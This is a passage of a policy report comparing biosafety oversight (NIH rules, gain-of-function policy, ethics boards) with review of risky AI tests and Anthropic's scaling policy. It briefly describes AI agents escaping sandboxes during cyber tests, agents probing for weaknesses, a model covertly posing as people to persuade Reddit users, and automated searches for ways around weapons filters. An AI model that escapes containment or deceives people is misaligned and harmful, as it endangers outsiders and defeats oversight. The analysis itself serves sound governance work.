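| The committee, before the start | Modifying agents in risk groups 2 to 4, transferring genes into people, growing more than 10 litres |
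| Nobody in advance, but the committee must receive notice when the work starts | Creating genetically modified rodents that need only BSL-1 |
| Nobody, under the Guidelines | Most work with a standard weakened strain of *E. coli* |

Universities can be stricter than NIH. Kennesaw State requires researchers to register even exempt work with its committee, and Richmond requires its committee's approval to confirm the containment level.

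A tuberculosis researcher's experiments could fall into several of these categories. Adding a gene that makes the bacteria glow would need the committee's approval. Adding resistance to an important drug to which the bacteria don't naturally become resistant would also need the NIH Director's approval. Growing unmodified bacteria falls outside the Guidelines because they cover only genetic engineering. NIH's draft would close this gap by extending the rules to natural agents that cause human disease.

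A committee needs at least five members, who together must understand the science and judge its risks to public health and the environment. At least two must represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. An institution that works at BSL-3 or BSL-4 needs a biological safety officer on the committee. Members may not help approve their own projects or those in which they expect to have a financial interest.

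If researchers start without approval, NIH can suspend, limit or end its funding for the project and for other genetic-engineering work at the institution. It can also require the institution to get NIH's approval before starting future projects. These penalties give the institution a reason to care about even one careless laboratory.

According to a table from NIH (2026) that compares the current and draft rules, the committee must get NIH's approval before it lowers the containment for any project. Institutions must report significant accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days, and certain exposures immediately. At BSL-3 and BSL-4, these include potential exposures.

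The draft would make the system stricter for dangerous work and lighter for routine work. NIH would still decide on first requests to lower containment for agents in risk groups 3 and 4, but local committees would decide on those for group 2. A single committee member could approve some low-risk research on the committee's behalf, which the current rules forbid. Institutions would have to post all incident reports on a public website, whereas today people have to use freedom-of-information law to request the reports NIH holds.

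### Research that could make a pathogen more dangerous

A high biosafety level does not settle whether an experiment should take place. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, created bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters said such work helps scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics feared that an escaped virus could start a pandemic.

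In October 2014 the US government stopped funding this kind of gain-of-function research, which gives an agent new or stronger properties, on influenza and two coronavirus diseases. Funding resumed in December 2017 under a new framework. A panel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had to review a project before the department funded it if scientists could reasonably expect the work to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years. Under a broader policy issued in May 2024, institutions would screen work with a long list of agents for dangerous kinds of experiment, and federal departments would also review the projects with the greatest pandemic potential.

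That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within 120 days. The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, more than 14 months after the order. It replaces the 2017 and 2024 policies and two older ones. It drops the list of agents and covers any biological agent if the research has one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, making it resistant to useful treatments and recreating an extinct pathogen.

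Federal agencies may not fund research that aims at such an outcome, achieves it or carries a substantial risk of it, even with better containment. Under the policy, a project's risk mitigation plan is not a plan for doing the forbidden research safely. This is the case left open in the cost comparison, where the best choice is not to run the experiment.

Research that could *potentially* have one of these outcomes may still get funding, after several steps:

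1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the proposal falls into the category.
2. If it may, the researcher and an institutional review entity, with at least five expert members who have no conflict of interest, weigh its risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering funding the project, they write a full assessment and a plan to prevent the forbidden outcomes.
4. A single independent review body for the whole government examines these documents, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation.
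5. The funding agency decides.

If a project turns out to involve research the policy forbids, the lead researcher must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. The researcher must also halt an approved project if its risk rises, and the institution and the agency then help determine whether the plan needs changes or another review. After a violation, an institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years. A false certification could also lead to claims under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

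Much of this system was not yet in place in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives agencies 90 days (until 18 October) to set up the review body and 120 days (until 17 November) to publish guidance. Research that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous stays on hold until both exist. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still told institutions to watch for NIH's guidance. It also listed the draft biosafety policy as under consideration, so the existing NIH Guidelines remained in force.

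Scientists disagree about the new policy. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes it and thinks case-by-case review is excellent for the grey areas, because no list can cover everything that research might produce. But Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article, reports that about half of the 40 projects still on hold since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. It cites Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter oversight, as saying that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. ASM, the professional body formerly called the American Society for Microbiology, objects more broadly. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country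 should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research.

The tuberculosis projects show the drawback of using a broad definition instead of a list. A broad definition covers dangers that no one has listed, but it leaves researchers and officials to guess what counts as serious harm to society, and a cautious official will stop too much research.

### How well the system works

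No one has a complete count of laboratory accidents. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell et al., 2024) lists 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes of pathogens from laboratories, based on a search of journals and news reports. These are minimums, since many accidents never reach a journal or newspaper. About half of the infections involved a single type of *Salmonella*, which laboratories usually handle at BSL-2. This is consistent with stricter levels protecting people better but doesn't prove it, because far more people work at BSL-2 than at BSL-4 and the study had no count of workers with which to compare infection rates.

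The United States has better figures for select agents, the pathogens and toxins that US law lists as especially dangerous. Henkel, Miller and Weyant (2012), in *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss and Release Reports in the United States*, counted 727 such reports to the CDC from 2004 to 2010, with 11 infections among laboratory workers. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* similarly describes laboratory accidents as frequent but usually of lower consequence.

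That record would be reassuring for most pathogens, but Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) argued in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that it is not reassuring for one that could start a pandemic. From select-agent data they estimated a 0.2 per cent chance of an infection per year in a BSL-3 laboratory. They multiplied this by the chance that the infection would spread widely and by the possible death toll, which gave an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does such research. Fouchier (2015) replied that figures from other laboratories did not apply to his because it had extra equipment and precautions. He calculated that an infection there would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years.

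That is more than twice the age of the universe. As with the particle colliders, an estimated risk this low mostly reflects the assumption that the safety argument is correct. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is very rough, but it is at least based on accidents that happened.

Many serious accidents begin when someone wrongly believes that a pathogen is harmless. In 2004 researchers in Beijing caught SARS after their institute used an ordinary laboratory to work with virus that it thought it had killed. Nine people fell ill and one died. In 2015 the US Army discovered that its Dugway laboratory had been sending out live anthrax as dead material for about a decade. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2016 that it had found 21 such failures to kill dangerous pathogens between 2003 and 2015. These accidents did not require a failure of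 containment at the original laboratory, because staff relied on a bad test and moved the pathogen out themselves. An AI developer could make the same mistake by relaxing containment after a model scores low on a capability test because it was badly prompted.

There is much less evidence about the committees. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a campaign group, asked several hundred of them for their minutes and reported that many could not or would not produce useful ones. The group later obtained records showing that a Texas A&M University worker had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in 2006 and the university had not told the CDC. The CDC suspended the university's select-agent research in 2007, and the university paid a $1 million settlement in 2008. The case is a good argument for public records, because outsiders found the infection. Since June 2025, according to Harvard Medical School's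 list, NIH has published the membership of all registered committees and has expected institutions to post their minutes.

Better records still don't show how often committees reject or improve a dangerous plan, or whether laboratories with good committees have fewer accidents. The new policy would give the government a little more information. Each year, its independent review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers declare that their work is not dangerous gain-of-function research.

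The largest gap is privately funded work. A company that takes no federal money can ignore both the NIH Guidelines and the July 2026 policy. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that, according to the policy itself, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new statute. Some laws apply whoever pays for the work. Anyone who holds a select agent must register with the government, and Cambridge still requires local permits for genetic engineering. But *M. tuberculosis* is not a select agent, so a privately funded laboratory outside Cambridge could make it more drug-resistant without asking either NIH or the select-agent programme.

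AI creates another gap because the July policy does not ban purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation that the government considers a concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a new group will monitor this field instead. A developer could therefore test whether its model can design a more dangerous virus without going through the review. The policy would apply if a federally funded laboratory then proposed to build the virus.

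### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels on the biosafety levels, but evaluators know less about a new AI model than a laboratory can usually look up about a biological agent. For example, people have studied the tuberculosis bacterium since 1882 and know how it spreads and which drugs kill it. Evaluators test a new model because they lack that kind of knowledge.

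Biologists get surprises too. In 2001, Australian researchers who hoped to develop a contraceptive for mice added an immune-system gene to mousepox, and the altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. Biologists handle such cases by starting with the properties of the parent virus, adding a margin for what the change might do, and stopping if the result is worse than expected. AI evaluators can do much the same, starting from the previous model, but they need a wider margin because a new model may improve at many unrelated tasks at once.

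Biologists' way of assessing a procedure transfers to AI better than their way of assessing a biological agent. An AI model is a little like bacteria in a sealed tube when it answers a multiple-choice quiz, and more like a culture in an open flask when it has a command line and a network connection. Assigning each model a single containment level would hide this difference. Biologists would not move every sputum sample into a BSL-3 laboratory just because growing the bacteria requires one.

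Physical barriers are also easier to check than software. Staff in a BSL-3 laboratory can read a gauge to see whether air is flowing inwards, and a broken fan sets off an alarm. A flaw in a sandbox may go unnoticed until an agent uses it, as OpenAI learned in July. The barriers in a good biological laboratory also tend to fail for different reasons. A torn glove, for example, doesn't affect the air filter. Several software barriers may share one operating system or one set of passwords, so a single flaw can defeat them all. This makes physical disconnection especially valuable as a backup.

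The most serious difference between pathogens and AI agents is that pathogens do not plan. They escape through spills, needle injuries or infected workers, and a deadlier virus is no better at getting through a filter than a mild one. Engineers can therefore estimate how often a barrier fails without knowing much about what is behind it. An AI agent may look for a weakness, try it and move on to another, and the most dangerous models may be the best at this. Laboratory accident rates are therefore almost no help in estimating how often such an agent would escape.

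Safeguards-off testing also reverses one of the best ideas from Asilomar, which was to work with weakened bacteria so that the organism itself would be part of the containment. With a model's refusals removed, containment depends entirely on the enclosure. Evaluators can still use part of the idea by first testing the enclosure with an older, less capable model.

For these reasons, AI developers should not expect four fixed levels to serve them as well as they serve microbiologists. A BSL-3 laboratory relies on decades of experience with the agents it holds and the building that contains them, while an AI sandbox with a similar label has no such record.

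### Why the approval procedure can still transfer

Very little in the approval procedure depends on microbes. A committee reviewing AI agents can also bar people from voting on their own projects, include outside members, keep minutes and decide before the work starts. The categories also adapt easily. A quiz might require only a notice to the committee, while a test with tools might require its prior approval. Open-ended exploration with the safeguards off might require approval from both the committee and a body outside the company.

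NIH's rule on lowering containment may be the most useful to copy. A developer's own staff could tighten a sandbox freely but would need someone else's consent to loosen it. That would catch small changes made under pressure in the middle of a test, such as opening one more connection so that the agent can install a package. The duty to halt and report within 24 hours would be just as useful, because staff would know in advance that an unexpected ability is a reason to stop. GovAI proposes a similar rule for automated biology laboratories, with conditions under which an experiment must halt for review.

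One objection is that a 90-day federal review is a long time for a company that releases several models a year. But NIH lets most work go ahead with local approval or none, and the July policy allows an urgent review within 30 days. A developer could also get a type of test approved once and reuse the approval while the model's expected abilities and the sandbox stayed within stated limits.

Biology's committees may not be good enough to copy. The institution appoints them, they depend on what researchers tell them, and nobody has shown how many accidents they prevent. The Texas A&M case is a reason to give outside members more power and to publish the records, but it is a weak argument for letting the research team approve its own work, since self-approval has all the same weaknesses and no outside members.

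NIH can enforce its rules because universities need its grants. That penalty does not transfer to a company that pays for its own AI tests, because the company has no grant to lose. A biosafety-style committee there would have only as much power as management chose to give it, unless a contract or a law gave it more.

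## Whether university ethics boards cover risky AI experiments

Universities also have committees that review experiments on people, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States. Some AI tests are experiments of this kind, including tests of how well a model persuades voters or how much it helps a novice in a laboratory. An IRB can refuse a study outright, but its job is to protect the study's participants, and an escaped AI agent would usually put other people at risk.

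### What a board may examine

Congress required these boards in 1974, after the public learned that government doctors had withheld syphilis treatment from hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, for decades. About 20 federal departments and agencies now follow the same basic regulation, the Common Rule. The rule applies mainly to research they carry out or fund, though many universities choose to review all their research on people the same way.

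HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the health department's version of the rule, requires a board to have at least five members, including one non-scientist and one person with no other tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, require changes to it or reject it, and it can suspend a study that breaks the agreed conditions or unexpectedly causes serious harm to subjects. University officials cannot overrule a rejection.

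An ethics board's review depends on the study having human subjects. A human subject is a living person whom a researcher learns about by dealing with them directly, or by using private information or biological samples that identify them. The board then asks whether the risks to the subjects are as small as possible, and reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge.

Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), reproduced in East Carolina University's *Criteria for IRB Approval*, ethics boards should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks. This limit makes sense for the regulation's own example, effects on public policy, since a board could otherwise block a study of prison sentences because its members disliked the reforms that might follow. But the same clause also excludes harm from misuse of the results. If a study finds a better way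 for novices to get a model's help with a pathogen, the board should consider whether a novice could fall ill during the study, but not whether a reader could later copy the method.

The clause is not what excludes an escape, however. An agent that leaves its sandbox and shuts down a hospital's computers does harm during the experiment, before anyone has applied the findings. The board has no say because the patients are not subjects, since nobody set out to collect information about them. Deleting the clause would therefore bring misuse into the review but still leave out failures of containment. Three kinds of AI test show the difference, assuming that each has federal funding:

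| Test | Human subjects | What the board could examine | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent attacks practice software in a sandbox | None | Nothing | An escape that harms outsiders |
| Novices attempt a laboratory task with a model's help | The novices | Their safety, consent and privacy | Later misuse of the method |
| A model argues with people who think it is human | The people it argues with | The deception and the use of their data | Use of the findings by propagandists |

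### Flawed patches for Linux

Linux is a free operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Developers propose changes to its core, the kernel, by emailing short pieces of code called patches, which maintainers review. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip a security flaw past the maintainers in a patch.

Wu and Lu (2020) describe the procedure in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*. They found three places in the kernel that were one condition short of a vulnerability, each of which they could connect to a real but minor bug. For each bug, they wrote a patch of fewer than five lines that seemed to fix it but supplied the missing condition. They emailed these patches from accounts that hid their identities. Once a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, the researchers were to point out the flaw, ask the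 maintainer not to apply the patch and send a correct one.

The researchers did not consult the university's ethics board first because they did not think they were studying people. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, accepted their paper. One reviewer briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed it up. When the researchers posted the abstract on Twitter in November 2020, people objected, and the conference chairs asked the researchers to go to the board. The board decided that the study was not human-subjects research and so was outside its jurisdiction, and the conference kept the paper.

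So the board ruled months after the last email, and it decided only whether the study fell within its remit, not whether the experiment was safe. IEEE S&P (2021), a statement by the conference's programme committee, adds that the researchers had given the board too little detail about what they did, and says it was a mistake to let them ask so late.

The dispute grew in April 2021, when another project by the same group drew attention to the paper. Linux's administrators banned the whole university from contributing. Machek (2021), in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, objected that the Linux side was still accusing the university of bad faith, although the Linux Foundation's own timeline dated the deceptive emails to 4–21 August 2020. Cutler (2021), in *Malicious commits to Linux kernel as part of university study*, relays a discussion that includes the computer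 science department's statement of 21 April. The department's leaders had learned the details of the research only that day, eight months after the emails. The researchers withdrew the paper. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) calls the project "inappropriately designed".

No flawed patch entered Linux. The conference committee found that the maintainers had rejected all three, though not necessarily because they noticed the flaws. But the researchers' main protection for Linux users was their own promise to send a second email in time, and a maintainer could have applied a patch before reading it. A fuller review by the board would have concentrated on the maintainers, whom the researchers had deceived and whose time they had wasted. The larger risk was to Linux users, who were not subjects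 on any reading of the rule. The committee thought the researchers could have learned at least as much, with far less risk, from a controlled experiment on a simulated software project. The same argument supports testing an AI agent on a copy of a company network.

People at the time disagreed about who should have checked the plan. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, was unhappy to learn only afterwards that he had been part of an experiment. Michael Oakes, who had led review boards for 20 years and was about to become Minnesota's interim research chief, told Times Higher Education (*Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting*, 2021) that oversight belonged with the department. He had a point about expertise, since the conference committee also thought that boards may know nothing about the ethics of computer security. But a department could check such experiments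 only if a rule required researchers to report their plans before they start.

The conference set up its own ethics committee, which could reject a paper regardless of its technical merit, even if a university board had approved the work. AI conferences have similar reviews. According to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and accepted several others only on conditions, and ICLR screened 190 papers with ethics flags in 2023. These reviewers are more likely than university boards to understand the work, but they see it only after the experiment is over. The prospect of rejection may make researchers more careful, but rejecting a paper cannot contain anything that went wrong during the experiment.

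### Secret persuasion on Reddit

A test of a model's persuasiveness is more clearly research on people. A University of Zurich team ran one for four months, starting in November 2024, on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users publicly mark the comments that change their minds, so the team had a ready-made measure of success.

The team randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. In the first, the model saw only the post. In the second, it also received the author's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views, which another model had guessed from the author's earlier posts. In the third, the team used a model it had further trained on comments that had changed someone's mind. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content. The Decoder, a technology news site, counts 1,783 AI comments. 404 Media's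 *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* found that in some of them the model posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

Unlike the Minnesota researchers, the team went to an ethics committee before it started. The committee warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging", according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The committee advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The forum's own rules banned undisclosed AI comments. But the university says the committee's assessments are recommendations with no legal force and that researchers are responsible for their own projects. The forum's moderators complained that the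 committee had reviewed arguments about general values, but the team then switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and filed a complaint. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but formally warned the lead researcher. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the team decided not to publish its results. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* adds that the committee plans stricter reviews and will consult online communities before such studies.

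An American board with jurisdiction could have refused the study, but it might also have approved it. The Common Rule lets a board waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk to subjects is minimal and the research could not practicably be done without the waiver. The Zurich team similarly argued that a realistic test needed people who did not know about it. The clearest advantage of the American system is that a team must go back to the board before using a changed design, unless the change is needed to protect subjects from immediate danger.

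### Stanford withholds the money

In 2020, Stanford University set up an Ethics and Society Review to cover the risks to society that its IRB leaves out. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, who designed it, describe how it works:

1. Researchers who apply to a participating grant programme write a statement about the risks of their project to society and what they will do about them.
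2. A panel of academics from several disciplines comments on the statement and may point out other risks.
3. The researchers and the panel revise the plan together, sometimes over several rounds.
4. The programme releases the money only when the process is complete. If the panel still thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, it tells the funder.

In its first year, the review covered 41 proposals to a Stanford AI grant programme. All the researchers who answered a survey were willing to use the process again, and 58 per cent said it had influenced the design of their project. Because the survey was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 77 per cent. The people who run the review also ran the survey, and it measured whether researchers found the process useful rather than whether it prevented harm, which is harder to measure.

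By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million of research, according to Stanford HAI (2024), a submission to the US National Science Foundation from scholars at the review and the university's AI institute. Bias came up in 80 per cent of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61 per cent.

One team wanted to build a model that predicts how toxic new chemicals are. The researchers realised that someone could use it to design poisons, and promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel asked for stronger measures. The team consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel for more help. The review then began to develop a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. An IRB would probably have had no reason to examine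 this project, because the danger came from the finished tool and not from anything done to a research subject.

The European Union has used a similar arrangement on a much larger scale. Every proposal in line for funding from Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020, went through an ethics review. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how applicants filled in a checklist of issues that included misuse, and two or more outside experts then screened many of the proposals. So a funder can ask about wider harm at more than one university.

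### Whether such a board could judge a frontier model test

Stanford's panel could ask whether testing a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) might harm people outside the experiment, because its remit includes them, but it would have much more trouble checking the answer. A panel that is good at spotting bias in medical data may not know whether a service for installing software gives an agent a way out of its sandbox. Stanford HAI suggests recruiting extra reviewers for proposals with unusual needs, which here would mean security engineers and, for some tests, virologists. The board would also need strict rules on conflicts of interest, because many of the people who know frontier models best work for the developers or receive funding from them.

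Another option is to expand what existing IRBs review, as *The Need for IRB Leadership to Address the New Ethical Challenges* recommends for research with portable brain scanners. A university could do this through its own policy, without a new regulation. But the Minnesota board had trouble even with a few emails about software, which suggests that a separate panel of specialists would do better.

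Confidentiality is a smaller obstacle to review than it seems. A test plan might describe an unreleased model or an unfixed flaw, but IRBs already review drug companies' confidential trial plans, and AI reviewers could sign similar agreements. However, this secrecy prevents outsiders from seeing whether the board is doing its job. The Linux experiment, for example, became controversial only because the researchers publicized it.

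Reviewing tests quickly enough is harder, because grant programmes review proposals in rounds, while a developer may want to test several versions of a model during one training run and add a new tool the same afternoon. Even with standing approval for a type of test, someone would have to notice when a test went beyond it. Even in the Zurich study, which lasted four months, the committee apparently did not hear about the new design in time.

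None of this would bind a private laboratory. The Common Rule does not cover a company that pays for its own research, even on human subjects, unless another law or an agreement requires the company to comply. Withholding a grant would not work on such a company, and neither would NIH's penalties. A university could impose a review on joint projects that use its staff or computers. That would be worth doing, but a company could avoid the review by running the test alone.

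*Ethical oversight in impact evaluations*, a November 2025 paper about social programmes rather than AI, proposes that outside advisers meet before a study begins and keep reviewing its risks while it runs. Researchers would usually keep the final decision, but they would have to list any advice they did not follow in their published work and explain why. That requirement might have made the Zurich team consider the committee's warning more carefully. It would restrain a developer less, because a developer can run a test and use the result without publishing anything.

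## The rules Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for themselves

Private AI developers do not need a university ethics board's approval for their tests, but many have published their own rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework that December. Both companies accept that protection should increase with the possible harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes good risk governance as "proportional, iterative, and exportable", and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to giving the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size. But the rules mostly cover training and releasing models, and neither document requires anyone's approval before a dangerous capability test.

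### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to have specific protections in place if a model reaches a specific ability. If the protections aren't ready, the developer delays release, further development or both. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington.

The commitment in his main example applies if a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, such as a biological one. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep a copy.

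People can support such a promise without agreeing on how soon models will become dangerous, because it requires little of a company until a model gets close to the stated ability. Karnofsky also hoped that companies would try out rules that governments could later enforce. By mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed promises of this kind, and 16 companies had said they would have something similar by a summit in France in early 2025.

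Both protections in Karnofsky's example guard against people who want weapons advice or want to steal the weights. Neither limits what the model itself can reach during a test. A protection that depends on a test result also still comes too late for that test. Karnofsky answers that a developer would probably have to pause at the first warning signs. Pausing helps only if those signs appear in an earlier model or at an earlier stage of training.

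### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic organised its early policy around AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels. By 2025 they looked roughly like this:

| Level | Models it was for | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program | Nothing special |
| ASL-2 | Models that know some dangerous things but give an attacker little practical help | Trained refusals, a usage policy, security against opportunistic thieves |
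| ASL-3 | Models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Filters on requests and answers, repeated attempts to break the safeguards, security against most criminal groups |
| ASL-4 and above | More dangerous models | Left largely open |

Anthropic left the highest levels of its safety policy vague on purpose while it waited to see how models developed, according to TuttoTech's Italian report *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026).

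The 2023 version partly addressed the timing problem. Anthropic would test models at intervals during training and leave a buffer, so that a model that passed would stay below the threshold even if its effective computing power grew sixfold. In October 2024 the company dropped the fixed buffer because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It instead asked for an argument that the model was far enough from the threshold, along with informal forecasts of how much more capable further training might make it.

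The October 2024 revision also treated testing separately from release. Before a general release, ASL-3 safeguards had to survive intensive attempts to break them. For internal use and safety testing, access controls and monitoring were enough. This is the closest the policy came to a rule about tests, but access controls mainly restrict who may use a model and don't necessarily limit what an agent can reach once it is running.

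In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule that out. This shows that a company can apply an if-then rule without a definite result. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. That may be right, but Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to approve the change.

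### The end of the pledge to pause

Until 2026 Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, promises a delay only for what the company calls "highly capable" models, and only in two situations:

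- **Anthropic is ahead.** If the company has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor is careful.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

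Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to delay if one careless competitor is close behind. The company says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

"Highly capable" is also a demanding standard. It means that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. A model could be excellent at helping people make biological weapons and still not qualify, though Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against that danger.

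The policy now has four capability thresholds, which cover known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in positions of trust, and automated research. None covers hacking ability, even though the break-ins of 2026 happened during cyber tests.

Anthropic separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and it says it cannot promise to follow them by itself. It also introduced public Risk Reports, due every three to six months, which assess the dangers of its current models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify those dangers. A second new public document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as firm commitments.

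According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set itself a goal in February 2026 of finding ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It reported success on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with reward programmes run between April and September. The work was useful and had a clear deadline, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

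### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

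The company had also found its thresholds harder to use than it expected. TuttoTech reports that several models came close to a threshold, but no one could say whether they had crossed it. In biology, the available tests could neither demonstrate a high risk nor rule one out. Anthropic had hoped that clear thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but the results were too ambiguous for that, and the US government had become less interested in regulation.

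Critics reply that other people had relied on the promise. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly but says that breaking the promise makes it harder to trust the company or coordinate with it. He notes that Karnofsky supported the change and now regards the earlier strategy of making specific commitments as a mistake. In a second post, Mowshowitz calls the new policy a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. He also cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks that if Anthropic won't follow the rules it recommends to everyone else, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

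Anthropic has a reasonable case against a unilateral pause. If its rivals carried on, the company might lose its influence during a long pause and prevent very little harm. That argument doesn't apply to containing tests, because a better sandbox costs far less than stopping development, and an agent that escapes from Anthropic's test adds to the total danger whatever its competitors do. The company could have dropped its promise to pause and still promised, without conditions, to contain its own dangerous tests.

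### What Anthropic's board and trustees can do

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision on each Risk Report and on any development or release plans that follow from it. They tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, normally after they have made the decision.

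Anthropic needs both its board and the trust to approve a Risk Report only when it thinks the industry as a whole is creating a high risk and justifies going ahead largely because its own models add little to that risk. The extra check is sensible because "others are doing worse" is a tempting excuse. The board must also approve changes to the policy, after consulting the trust.

Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Without such a demand, Anthropic must arrange one only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have about 30 days to comment publicly, but they cannot block a decision.

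The trust's greatest power is choosing directors. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust can choose four of the seven, while the founders effectively control the other three. But the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could do this to neutralise the trustees in a fight over whether to delay a model for more tests. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion.

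Under the policy, outside reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. No such rule applies to the people who make the decision, although biosafety committees have one.

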